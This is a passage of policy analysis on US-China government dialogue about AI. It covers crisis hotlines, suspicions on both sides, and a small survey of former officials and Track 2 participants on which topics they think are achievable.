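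Washington has kept tightening chip controls while the talks proceed, which weakens the worry about delay. A more serious objection is that Beijing may not answer a call in an AI emergency, and the official calling may take the silence as a sign of guilt. Kelly and colleagues think the two governments need a habit of talking before the first crisis, and Godek and Elmgren would build one through routine meetings. Such meetings would help if calls went unanswered because of unfamiliarity, but they would help less if Chinese leaders chose not to answer, as they may have done in 2023.

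Chinese sceptics also have grounds for suspicion. In July, Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended the dialogue as a way to see where China is going with AI. Without it, she said, the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument reassures hawks in Washington, but it may also give Chinese officials a reason to send delegates who say nothing.

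Former negotiators and Track 2 participants also disagree about what is achievable. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people involved in Track 2 or AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics. Both groups thought the topics valuable. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about almost every topic.

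Thirteen people drawn largely from one man's contacts can't represent either profession. People who expect dialogue to work are also more likely to spend their time on it, while former officials may be judging AI by bad experiences on other subjects. The gap still matters to experts who want officials to listen, because officials will discount a proposal if they think its author has never had to get Beijing to accept one. Kimmel wants the experts to adapt their arguments to policymakers worn down by years of failed talks, and officials to spend more time around the Track 2 meetings.
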